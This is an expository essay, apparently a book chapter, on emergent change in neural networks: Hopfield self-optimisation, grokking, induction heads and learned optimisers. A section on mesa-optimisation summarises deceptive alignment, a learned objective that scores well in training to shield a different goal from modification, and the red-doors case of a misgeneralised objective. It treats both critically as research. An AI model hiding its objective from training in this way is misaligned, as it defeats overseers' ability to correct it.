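With a high learning rate, the network strengthens the first few states it visits before it has sampled enough others for their mistakes to cancel out. Later restarts then fall into the same valley and deepen it. In the ring experiment, a learning rate of 0.00003 produced a single block, but a run at twice that rate, 0.00006, became stuck with two.

Problems with a concrete meaning make it easier to see what has gone wrong. Weber, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks*, translated satisfiability problems into weights. Solving such a problem means finding out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Their network solved a liars puzzle with 50 people and 34 statements, and it coloured a checkerboard correctly. They then gave it a map of South America to colour with two colours. The map needs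 four to avoid clashes, so the aim was to find the least bad colouring.

In one version, Weber, Koch and their co-authors weighted each border by its length. The network gave Costa Rica the same colour as its neighbour Panama, although the other colour would have carried no energy penalty. Under the original weights, changing that one colour would have lowered the energy, so a network without learning could never have stopped there. But learning had altered the weights so much that the state was stable and the constraint was, in the paper's words, broken "forever". Lowering the learning rate from 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ fixed the problem.

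This failure looks just like success because every start leads to the same stable state. Only a comparison with the saved original weights reveals the mistake. An engineer who took convergence as a sign of a good solution would have accepted the map.

Another version of the map went wrong for a different reason. With all the constraints weighted equally, leaving a country uncoloured broke fewer of them than colouring it would have, and the network left three countries without a proper colour. A conventional solver gave the same result, so learning was not the cause. When Weber and colleagues gave five times as much weight to the constraints requiring exactly one colour per country, every country got a colour, but there were more clashes at the borders.

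The method has little practical value, and Watson and colleagues never claimed that it was a general-purpose optimiser. Weber and her co-authors say that it is too slow to compete with modern satisfiability solvers, and it can't prove that a problem has no solution. Their version handles only conditions that involve at most two variables, and it does badly on problems without much structure. For the liars puzzle they had to tune the learning rate to the particular sequence of random numbers, whereas the checkerboard needed a rate of only 8 × 10⁻²¹, which does little more than break exact ties.

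They were interested in how little machinery the process requires. Each weight changes according to the two units it joins, with no reward signal or central controller. Woodward and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulated network of spiking neurons, which communicate by the timing of brief pulses, although they say the model needs further work to be realistic. Other researchers have applied the same idea to models of gene regulation, the nervous system of a nematode worm and ancient political institutions. These are all models, and none shows that a natural system works this way.

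### From recall to problem solving

Successful self-optimisation makes a Hopfield network useless as a memory. Watson and colleagues remark that a Hopfield network that was really good at optimisation would map every stimulus to the same pattern. Once the network has converged, it gives one answer, or its inverse, to any cue. The rule that Hopfield used to store many patterns destroys the network's ability to tell patterns apart when it keeps operating on the network's own states.

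This is much better evidence for premise 2 than the diffusion models, since a single network changes while it runs and nobody chooses the states it learns. The researchers do choose the learning rate and the timing of the restarts, so the process isn't fully self-contained. The storage rule serves a new function here, but no finished memory turned itself into a solver, because in the standard simulation the weights encode constraints from the beginning and no one has stored any patterns in them.

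Premise 3 gets partial support. The network converges on one unusually low-energy state with 1,000 learning restarts, but not with zero. This behaviour differs in kind from recall, but it is only an improvement on Hopfield and Tank's use of the network, because a plain network with these weights already lowers the energy of the problem. The search is also directly visible in the settling and the restarts, whereas researchers would first have to find a learned optimiser inside a transformer.

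### Agency, creativity or optimisation

Some researchers who study self-optimisation describe it as a form of agency. Richard Watson proposed in 2024 that a system is an agent if its parts organise themselves so as to "exhibit goal-directed behavior greater than that which they exhibit as individuals". Weber and colleagues adopt this as a minimal notion of agency and take the goal to be the state that satisfies most of the original constraints. The most persuasive fact in their favour is that, after learning, a single flip can raise the original energy, whereas every flip in a plain network lowers it. The network can therefore pass through worse states on its way to a better one, which they describe as giving up short-term gains for long-term ones.

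Weber and her co-authors also argue that the process is creative, using a 2023 definition by Green and colleagues: "Internal attention constrained by a generative goal". They treat the learned weights as internal attention and the original weights as the constraints, and they count the goal as generative because the answer isn't in memory at the start. They are not sure that the definition's conditions are sufficient, and they note that some researchers would also require intention, to avoid counting mere generation as creativity.

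The case for plain optimisation seems stronger. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which go back to the 1990s, sample good candidate solutions, record which values tend to occur together and use the record to produce better candidates. Watson, Buckley and Mills placed their method close to this family. The squared-overlap formula also explains the uphill flips without the idea of sacrifice, because each flip still lowers the energy under the current weights and looks like a sacrifice only when measured by the original energy.

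A more serious problem for the claim of agency is that nothing in the network registers whether a state is good or bad, because it never evaluates a state by the original weights alone. At too high a learning rate, it converges on a worse-than-average state just as firmly as it converges on a good one at the right rate. A thermostat at least measures the temperature it controls. Watson's definition is broad enough to include the network anyway, but it probably also includes many ordinary optimisation programs. Calling the network an agent doesn't help predict anything about its behaviour that the formula doesn't already predict.

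Weber and her co-authors suggest that, in a real system, the learning process should set its own rate. If a network compared its final states with the original constraints and slowed its learning whenever those states got worse, there would be a stronger case that it was pursuing a goal.

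## Networks that reorganise during training

A language model learns from an outside training program, whereas a self-optimising Hopfield network learns from its own states. Even so, some networks trained by an outside program switch to a different way of producing answers part-way through training, although the program, examples and loss function stay the same. Researchers have closely studied two such switches, one in networks that learn to add and one in networks that learn to copy.

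### Filling in a table

Grokking is a sudden rise in a network's accuracy on unseen cases long after it has fitted its training cases. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*, for which they trained a small transformer to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. Modular arithmetic works like a clock. Modulo 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and then start again, so 3 + 4 = 2. The researchers gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 4 comes after 3. They trained it on part of the table and tested it on the rest.

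In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97 and the network trained on half of the table. Accuracy on that half was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. Anyone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network had only memorised the half it trained on.

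The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. When the share is large, accuracy on seen and unseen entries tends to rise together, but the delay grows quickly as the share shrinks. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects and the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never got past memorisation in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

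### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes after the switch. They studied a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For addition modulo 5, the same calculation is short enough to do by hand.

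Place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72° apart. Each number then has two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 3 sits at 216°, with coordinates −0.81 and −0.59, and 4 sits at 288°, with coordinates 0.31 and −0.95. Multiplying these coordinates in the right combinations gives the coordinates of the sum (A and B are the angles of the two numbers):

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) ≈ −0.81

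sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) ≈ 0.59

That point is at 144°, which is the position of the number 2. To pick an answer, the network scores every candidate c by how near it lies to this point:

score(c) = cos(2π(3 + 4 − c)/5)

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The network answers 2. It doesn't need to have seen 3 and 4 together, because each number has the same coordinates in every pair. A memorised table can't be used to answer a pair missing from it.

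Modulo 113, one circle would hardly be enough, because the two best wrong answers would each score 0.998 and the right answer would score 1. Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five circles, on which consecutive numbers lie 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart instead of one. These spacings are the network's key frequencies. On the first circle, an answer wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one place short of a full turn. But if the scores from all five circles are added with equal weight, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

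The evidence for this account is unusually direct. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five key frequencies from the network's output, the loss rose significantly. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change.

### The jump comes last

Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through saved copies of the network and measure how much it had relied on them at each stage. One measurement removed the five frequencies and recorded the damage on the training pairs. Another kept only those frequencies and recorded how well the network did. Together they divide training into three periods, measured in passes through the training set:

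| Passes | Unseen sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Loss stays high | It memorises the training pairs and does not use the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Loss stays high | The circle method gradually takes over on the training pairs |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Loss suddenly falls | The remains of the memorised solution disappear |

For some 8,000 passes, the network changed its method while its results on both seen and unseen sums stayed flat. The sudden improvement came only after the circle method was in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the lag to noise from the memorised solution, which still contributes to the output and outweighs the right answer on unseen pairs.

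The switch is therefore much more gradual inside the network than in its test results. But these measurements can only be made after training, because they use the five frequencies found in the finished network.

### Why memorisation gives way

The usual explanation is weight decay, a common addition to the training rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × ∂L/∂w

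λ sets the strength of the decay. The optimiser that Nanda and colleagues used also rescales the last term. They set η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so each step removed 0.1% of every weight. A weight that did nothing to lower the loss would shrink to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps.

Once the network has memorised its training pairs, the loss is close to zero and does little to push the network towards one method over another. Weight decay still pushes it towards whichever method produces the same answers with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes this as a competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. In the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks with less weight decay took longer to generalise, and those without weight decay or another form of regularisation never did.

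*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests the explanation on other tasks. Its theory predicts a delay only where memorising takes much larger weights than generalising. This is the case in modular multiplication, and all 20 runs showed the delay. In sparse parity, where the network has to determine whether the number of 1s among a few chosen bits is odd, memorising doesn't take larger weights than generalising. Accuracy on unseen cases passed 95% at the same time as training accuracy, which supports the theory because a delay would have contradicted it.

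Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues switched it off for their million-step run. In their other experiments it was the most useful single addition, more than halving the data needed compared with most alternatives. Thilak and colleagues propose that instabilities in the optimiser can have a similar effect, which Nanda and colleagues mention as a possible way to reconcile these results.

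He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most complete recent account in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They studied a simpler network without attention, which had 512 hidden units and learned addition modulo 23. Each unit's random initial weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. Training strengthens all of them, but a frequency grows faster if it is already strong and if the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are well aligned at that frequency. Small initial advantages therefore widen until a single frequency dominates the unit. The researchers compare this to a lottery in which the random initial weights are the tickets.

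A single unit gives only a noisy vote for each answer. He and colleagues proved that most of the noise cancels if the units are spread evenly over all frequencies and starting angles. For inputs x and y, the combined vote for answer j is then proportional to

−1 + (p/2)[j = x + y] + (p/4)[j = 2x] + (p/4)[j = 2y]

where p is the modulus and each square bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer 2 gets 1.5. Answers 1 and 3 get 0.25 each, because twice 3 is 1 and twice 4 is 3, and answers 0 and 4 get −1. The extra votes for 2x and 2y are errors that never cancel, but they are too small to change the winner.

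He and colleagues then trained the network on three-quarters of the table with weight decay, and it grokked. It memorised the training pairs within about 1,000 steps, beginning with those that appeared in both orders, such as 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, while accuracy on the test pairs fell from about 5% to zero. After that, the strongest frequency in each unit kept growing while weight decay removed the weaker ones, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main influence on the network, and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

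If He and colleagues are right, the memorising network already contains a cluttered version of the circle method, rather than a separate lookup table that has to be replaced, and generalisation comes largely from removing the clutter. The total size of the weights fell in the transformer while the circle method formed, but in the simpler network it kept growing during the first stage of generalisation. The two experiments differ in architecture and in the share of all possible examples used for training, so both descriptions may be accurate. The proofs by He and colleagues cover idealised conditions, and their evidence for three stages of grokking comes from measurement.

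Not every network goes through a long memorising stage. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of its table because the delay disappears with larger fractions. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly non-standard set-up. Grokking also occurs outside ordinary classifiers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds it, along with the same periodic structure, in image generators that learn to add.

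### How a transformer learns to copy

Language models go through a different switch early in training, when they acquire induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies whatever came after it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism with two parts. Take the sequence K 7 M K, after which the model should predict 7:

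1. A previous-token head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the symbol just before it. The position of the 7 now carries the information "7, preceded by K".
2. A copying head in a later layer works from the final K. It looks for a position with the label "preceded by K", finds the 7 and makes 7 a more probable next symbol.

The second step uses the attention formula for transformers. If the scaled matching score is 4 for the position of the 7 and 0 for the other three positions, the head takes e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 95%, of its information from the 7. The rule works for any pair of symbols, including random pairs that never appeared together in training.

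The copying head needs labels that another head has already written, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues confirmed that their one-layer models never did. They altered the architecture so that a head could match on a blend of each position and the one before it. With that change, one-layer models showed the improvement that usually comes with induction heads, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual.

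The ability that improves is in-context learning, which usually means getting better at a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it more broadly, as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The difference was less than 0.15 before the switch and about 0.4 afterwards. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. Nearly all of the change took place between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, a period in which the experimenters had scheduled no change in the learning rate or weight decay.

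Some predictions got worse after the switch. The opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models gave "Potter" less probability than before, because copying the word that had followed "Mrs" earlier would produce "Dursley". Such declines are easy to miss because the average over many tokens improved.

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest for small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from those models and found that almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. For large models they had only correlations, in some cases based on just 15 copies of the model saved over all of training. Another change at the same time, such as the model learning in general to combine its layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

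### Ten runs of each size

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied how much the timing varies from run to run. They used Pythia, a family of language models published with checkpoints, which are copies saved throughout training. Their study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million adjustable numbers, with ten runs of each size that started from different random weights. After the early steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000.

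In one test, the model read a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and had to supply the missing digit. Baherwani and colleagues counted the ability as present once the right digit was the model's most probable next token. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, only some runs had learned the task by the end of training. Successful runs of the same size acquired the ability at different times, though larger models acquired it earlier on average.

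Within a run, the probability of the right digit stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. At the same point, attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly became sharply focused, one of them on the previous token and another on the digit to copy. Baherwani and colleagues saw similar jumps in three other tests: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name from two in a sentence.

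To test whether the attention patterns were responsible, the researchers ran the first checkpoint with the ability and the one just before it on the same prompt. They copied one head's attention pattern from the later model into the earlier one, without changing the earlier model's weights, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for each head, then copied the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect all at once. This closed most of the performance gap between the two models. Copying fewer heads helped less, so the ability depends on several heads together.

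This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing because it comes from changing the attention patterns directly. It shows that the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information once its attention went to the right places. But the two checkpoints are neighbours, so it shows this only for the last stretch before the ability appears, not for a model much earlier in training. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to demonstrate the result, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would with heads chosen in advance.

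They relied on single prompts because the onset varied even between prompts for the same task, so averaging over many prompts would make the rise look smoother. For the 410-million-parameter model, they compared the heads selected for different copying prompts. Pairs of prompts shared about 23% of their heads on average, against about 5% by chance, but in one run the overlap was hardly above chance. The model seems to reuse some heads from prompt to prompt, though many differ.

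How sharp the jump looks also depends on the measure. Probability is continuous, so the jump doesn't come from an all-or-nothing score. But probability follows an S-shaped curve as the right answer's lead in the network's internal score grows. With two main candidates, it rises from 5% to 95% as that lead goes from −3 to +3. Steady internal progress could therefore produce some of the abruptness, much as gradual progress did in grokking.

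### Giving the network the right pattern

Nobody knows exactly what a model should attend to when it processes ordinary language. Baherwani and colleagues therefore built tasks in which the right pattern is known. In the simplest, the network reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each new bit indicates whether three particular bits from the first group contain an odd number of 1s. The positions of those bits stay the same throughout a training run, but the network has to discover them.

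The loss stayed level for long periods between sudden drops. During one drop that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the network learned the right three inputs for one output bit, and two of its eight attention heads narrowed their attention to those inputs at the same time. The researchers then raised the matching scores for the correct inputs in every head. The loss now fell smoothly, without plateaus, and the network learned the task almost at once. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight of the 16 inputs, a network without this change had made almost no progress after 10,000 training steps. With the raised scores, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000.

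The number of possibilities is a likely reason for the difference. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. This would also fit their finding that patterns covering about half of the inputs are the hardest to learn, while patterns covering one input or all of them are easy.

In a second task, each cell in a row depended only on the cells next to it in the previous row. The pattern was simple, but longer rows made it harder to find, and with rows of 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When attention was biased towards those neighbouring cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length. Because the bias solves the hardest part of the problem for the network, these experiments show where the difficulty lies but not how an unaided network eventually overcomes it.

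Adding attention heads also helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so more heads give more chances of finding the right one. This could explain why larger language models learn to copy sooner. However, Baherwani and colleagues tested no language model with more than a billion parameters, and all the abilities they tested were elementary. Their artificial tasks also have fixed patterns, whereas an induction head has to attend to a different place whenever the input changes.

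Learning to copy in a language model only partly resembles grokking. The training loss falls as the model learns to copy, whereas in grokking the network has already fitted its training data, so the training loss barely changes.

### A new kind of behaviour?

Under premise 3, some changes are of a new kind. Addition on a circle probably meets Zhao's strict standard of mechanistic emergence, since it differs in kind from memorising pairs and removing it destroys the ability. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further, describing the switch as a move from memorisation to "systematic understanding". The findings of He and colleagues weaken that contrast, because their memorising network already contained a rough form of the later method.

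Addition is weaker evidence of behaviour that nobody planned, because the researchers wanted correct sums and got them, although none of them specified the circle. Copying is better evidence, because the training score measures only how well the model predicts the next token, and the ability to continue an arbitrary repeated sequence is a by-product. But any good predictor of text arguably ought to use repetition, and Olsson and colleagues say that using earlier text is in some sense what such a model is for. The worse prediction for "Mrs Potter" is harder to describe as part of anybody's plan.

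### What does the rearranging?

During grokking, the training program computes and applies every change to the network's weights, using data and a loss that also come from outside the network. If the program stops, the weights stay as they are, and a network that has only memorised its sums will never learn to add. This is an argument against the common description of grokking as a network reorganising itself.

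But the program contains nothing about circles or copying. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The same rule operates before, during and after the switch. Runs of the same Pythia model learned to copy at different times, and some runs of small models never did, so the rule and the architecture alone don't determine the outcome. In He and colleagues' experiments, how fast a frequency grew depended on its current size and alignment, which are properties of the network.

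So it is more accurate to treat the network and the training program as one system, because each update depends on both the current weights and the rule. A designer can still influence the result. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the expectation that a network built without room for other solutions will skip the long memorising phase, and the attention bias in the artificial tasks had a similar purpose. But in both cases the designer had to know the right mechanism beforehand.

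Support for premise 2 depends on which system is meant. The network and program together can change the network's connections, and their behaviour can change long after the designer has fixed the architecture, the data and the loss. Grokking and copying are strong evidence for the premise in that sense, but they give no reason to expect a network to reorganise its weights once training has stopped for good. Many deployed systems fall in between because developers go on training them with new data, so a test result applies to the checkpoint tested. The adding network failed on unseen sums after 9,000 passes and succeeded after 14,000, but a test on its training pairs would have given the same result both times.

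After its weights are frozen, a model with an induction head still copies from whatever text it receives, so two users can get different continuations of the same final word if different text came before it. Training has made the model's later behaviour depend more on text that the designer never saw.

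## Learned optimisers inside predictors

An induction head lets a model with fixed weights adapt to new text, but only by copying. A trained network might also contain a learned optimiser, a procedure that searches for a solution or improves one each time the network runs. Training already searches over weights, so a learned optimiser would add a second search, whose target nobody chose directly.

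*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of a learned optimiser. It calls a system an optimiser if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that fits this description is called a mesa-optimiser, and its objective is called the mesa-objective. The definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

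The learned objective can differ from the training objective without any sign during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things would score as well in those mazes as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that seeks red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture.

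"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser scores well in training in order to protect a different objective from modification. The mesa-optimiser would need to have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, model the training process and expect the modification to end eventually. The paper calls this part of its analysis speculative.

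### Adapting, optimising and pursuing a goal

A system can adapt to its input, run an optimisation procedure or pursue a goal in the world without doing the other two.

A lookup table neither adapts nor searches. It stores a separate answer for every input, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such a model can never be a mesa-optimiser. A copying circuit adapts, and arguably searches too, because its attention head scores every earlier position. But the score measures only whether a label matches, and the circuit never compares possible answers by how good they would be. It is at most a borderline case, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition.

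A thermostat pursues a goal in a minimal sense, since it steers a room towards a set temperature, but it follows one fixed rule and does not compare alternatives. Route-planning software compares many routes by travel time but does not drive the car. A chess network is harder to classify by inspection, because training, not a programmer, determined how it picks a move.

### Why training might produce a second search

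Hubinger and colleagues argue that internal search pays off when a network faces many different situations. Their toy model measures optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest over all N situations. Each situation then gets

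(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = 10x. With 5 situations, a network with no internal search gets 20 bits in each, while a network devoted entirely to search (x = 10) gets 10. With 20 situations, the first network gets only 5 bits in each and the second still 10. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are questionable, such as the assumption that a given search ability takes the same amount of optimisation to produce however varied the situations are.

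A second argument, based on compression, is that a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than the list of turns through one long maze, so a training process that favours short descriptions might find the general method even if it is given only one maze. A third argument applies especially to models that predict human writing. People plan and choose, so a good predictor of what they write may need mechanisms for representing planning, which it could also use to plan.

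Other pressures work against learned search. Some tasks don't need it, such as noughts and crosses, where simple rules are enough for perfect play. A limit on computing time favours ready-made heuristics over search. Gradient descent also changes a network in small steps, and half of a search procedure may be useless, so training would then have no path of steady improvement towards a complete one.

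### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

The best-understood candidate for a learned optimiser fits straight lines. Suppose the input contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and then asks for the value at 3. Ordinary gradient descent would fit y = wx by starting at w = 0 and lowering the loss ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)². With a step size of 0.1, each step is

w ← w − 0.1 × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = w − 0.5(w − 2)

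Each step halves the distance between the slope and 2. The slope goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, and the prediction for 3 goes 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25, approaching 6.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that layers of linear attention can make exactly these predictions without storing w. Linear attention drops the exponential and the division from the usual attention formula, so the head weights each position by its raw matching score. With suitable parameters, an example's score is its x times the query's x, and the head multiplies each example's y by that score and adds the results. For the query 3, the scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and the first layer adds 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3 to the prediction.

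The same layer also updates the examples. It subtracts from each y the part that a slope of 1 accounts for, which leaves 1 and 2. The next layer does the same calculation with these remainders:

| Layers completed | Remainders | Added by the last layer | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

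(Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, so the step size here would be 0.2 in their notation.)

To test whether training finds weights like these, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on random problems, each with ten examples generated by a new linear rule. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights were so close to the hand-built ones that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. Predictions from both sets also got worse by the same amount on inputs larger than those in training. This is good evidence that they use the same method, because different methods that agree on familiar inputs often disagree on unfamiliar ones.

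Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer to compensate for the loss being steeper in some directions than others. When each x and its y arrived at separate positions, as in ordinary text, a two-layer model learned to copy them together first and then take a single gradient step. The match was weaker with standard attention, and von Oswald and colleagues limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that Ahn and colleagues have since supported part of this in theory, by proving that a simplified linear transformer with the best possible weights performs one gradient step with a separate scaling for each direction.

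Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimisers. The term seems generous for a single layer. Starting from a slope of zero, it only adds up products of inputs and targets, much as Hebbian storage adds up products of unit states in a Hopfield network. The term fits several layers better, because each layer corrects the errors left by the one before, and Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary gradient descent as an optimiser. But the number of layers fixes the number of steps, and the network never computes the loss itself, only the corrections that reduce it. It also doesn't pursue anything in the world. Its inner objective of fitting the examples is a direct means to the accurate predictions that training rewards, so it doesn't support the worry about red doors.

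### What would count as evidence of search

Good answers don't show that a network contains a learned optimiser, because a large stock of heuristics can also produce them. Finding information about a future step inside the network is better evidence, but the network may not use that information. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from its presence alone.

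To show convincingly that a network performs search, researchers would need to identify several candidates inside it and an internal score for each. Raising the score of a losing candidate should then make the network select it, and changing what the score measures should change the network's selections in situations absent from training. No single test would rule out heuristics, but a network relying on a long list of heuristics would be unlikely to pass every test.

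The most detailed evidence comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero is an engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network on its own. They gave it puzzles with one clearly best line of play and looked for signs of the third move (the player's second) while the network was choosing the first.

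Researchers ran three tests on a chess-playing network. In the first, they replaced the network's internal numbers for a single square with those from a run on a slightly altered board. Doing this to the square where the third move would land had an outsized effect on the odds the network gave the right first move. In the second, they cut a single attention link that carried information from that square back to the square of the first move, which also had an outsized effect. In the third, they trained a small separate model, called a probe, to read the third move from the network's internal numbers.

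These tests show that the network represents a future move and uses it, but not that it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) comes closer, with evidence that the same network considers several lines of play and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot from position to position. Leela's network also learned from the results of an external search program that people wrote, because its training rewards it for matching how often that program visited each move.

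The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network ranked highest after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. All three of Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, though the two interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers steered the network's internal activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

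Leela's predictions about the resulting positions are stronger evidence against the idea of one unified optimiser. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose. A system that searched for the best chance of winning by its own estimate would have played the right move. However, the network produces those estimates only when someone runs it on the later positions, so they may not be available when it chooses. Leela seems to contain a look-ahead procedure that competes with learned habits, so finding such a procedure in a network doesn't establish what the network will do.

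### Trained language models

For language models, the evidence is thinner. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of context on a transformer layer is equivalent to a change in its weights. A case with single numbers gives the idea. Say a weight of 2 receives the number 3 when the model reads only the query, and 5 when it also reads some examples. The output with the examples is 2 × 5 = 10. A weight of 10/3 would give the same output from the query alone, since 10/3 × 3 = 10. For a full weight matrix W, let a be what it receives without the context and δ the difference that the context makes. The smallest equivalent change is

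ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

The equivalent change to the weights has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Dherin and colleagues show that as more of the context arrives, the equivalent weights change in steps that can be written as gradient descent.

The result is exact, but it is poor evidence of a learned optimiser. The model never computes the changed weights. The equivalence also holds for any prompt, even one without examples, and for an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues say that the gradient-descent form follows from simple algebra, because any sequence of additions can be written that way. They do report that the implied changes closely track real training in transformers that learn linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem to a wider range of transformer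 blocks and leaves models trained on language for later work.

Some researchers have tested language models directly for planning. When writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, a model could plan by choosing the final word first and writing towards it, or improvise by choosing one word at a time and dealing with the rhyme only when it got there. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out causal criteria for telling these apart and applied them to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Gemma improvised on a poem task for which earlier researchers had found planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. On programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. Further training to follow instructions refined the model's existing planning rather than creating it.

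*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that a probe can read from information that the model uses. In all three model families it covers, information suited to planning appeared at the line break as models got larger. But models did not necessarily use this information, even when it was strong, and whether planning affected the output depended on the particular size and architecture. A probe alone would therefore have overstated how common planning is.

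These results suggest that some text predictors prepare for words they have yet to write. This gives some support to premise 3, because the training score doesn't measure planning. The results don't establish that the models contain a learned optimiser in Hubinger's sense, since a model can choose a rhyme through a single strong association, without comparing candidates by a score. Planning a line of verse is also very different from having a goal in the world.

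### Do tools stay tools?

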